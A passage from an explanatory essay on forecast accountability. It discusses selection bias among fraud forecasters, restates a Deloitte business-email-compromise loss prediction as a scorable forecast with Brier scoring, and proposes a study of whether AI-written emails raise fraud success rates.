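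A government agency probably gets more blame for missing a threat than for warning about one that never comes, which would push it towards warning. Sceptics have an incentive too, because a researcher who contradicts alarming headlines gets attention. Forecasters with something to sell can still be right, as Hoxhunt was about phishing kits.

Selection can mislead people even when every forecaster is honest. Suppose 20 companies each predict that a different kind of fraud will double within a year, and each kind has an independent 10% chance of doubling. The chance that at least one company is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Any company that was right will quote its prediction for years, and the others will probably stop mentioning theirs. A customer who sees only a successful forecast will think the company that made it has unusual insight.

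People also hear about alarming forecasts more often than dull ones. A 2023 prediction that language models would make little difference to BEC losses over the next two years would have been quite accurate, but it would not have made headlines. A public register of predictions entered before the data arrive would preserve the dull forecasts and the failed ones.

### A forecast that could fail

Deloitte's prediction about email fraud needs the fewest changes because it already includes an amount and a year. A version written in December 2026 might look like this.

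| Part | Rewritten forecast |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Reported US losses from business email compromise of at least $4 billion |
| Date | Calendar year 2027 |
| Source | The total first published in the FBI's annual IC3 report, due in spring 2028 |
| Comparison case | $3.3 billion, if losses keep growing as they did from 2022 to 2025 |
| Probability | 25% |

The forecast should be void if the FBI changes its definition of BEC or publishes no figure by the end of 2028.

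To reach $4 billion, losses would have to rise 31% in two years. They rose by more than that in two of the five two-year periods between 2019 and 2025, but both ended by 2022. Based on the recent record alone, the probability would be nearer 15%, but the increase in attempted wire-transfer fraud in 2026 is a reason to set it higher.

Anyone who still expects the $11.5 billion in losses that Deloitte forecast can now make a forecast that can be scored, and should put the chance of losses reaching $4 billion at 90% or more. If losses come to $3.5 billion, a 90% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a 25% forecast gets about 0.06, where lower is better. If losses come to $5 billion, the scores are 0.01 and about 0.56.

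Losses above $4 billion would show that BEC was growing faster, but not that AI was the reason. To test that, banks and an email security company could sample BEC emails sent to similar businesses in 2027, estimate which ones were written by AI, and compare how often each kind led to a payment. If the AI-written emails succeeded no more often than the others, and criminals were sending no more emails than before, AI would probably not be the cause of the increase.
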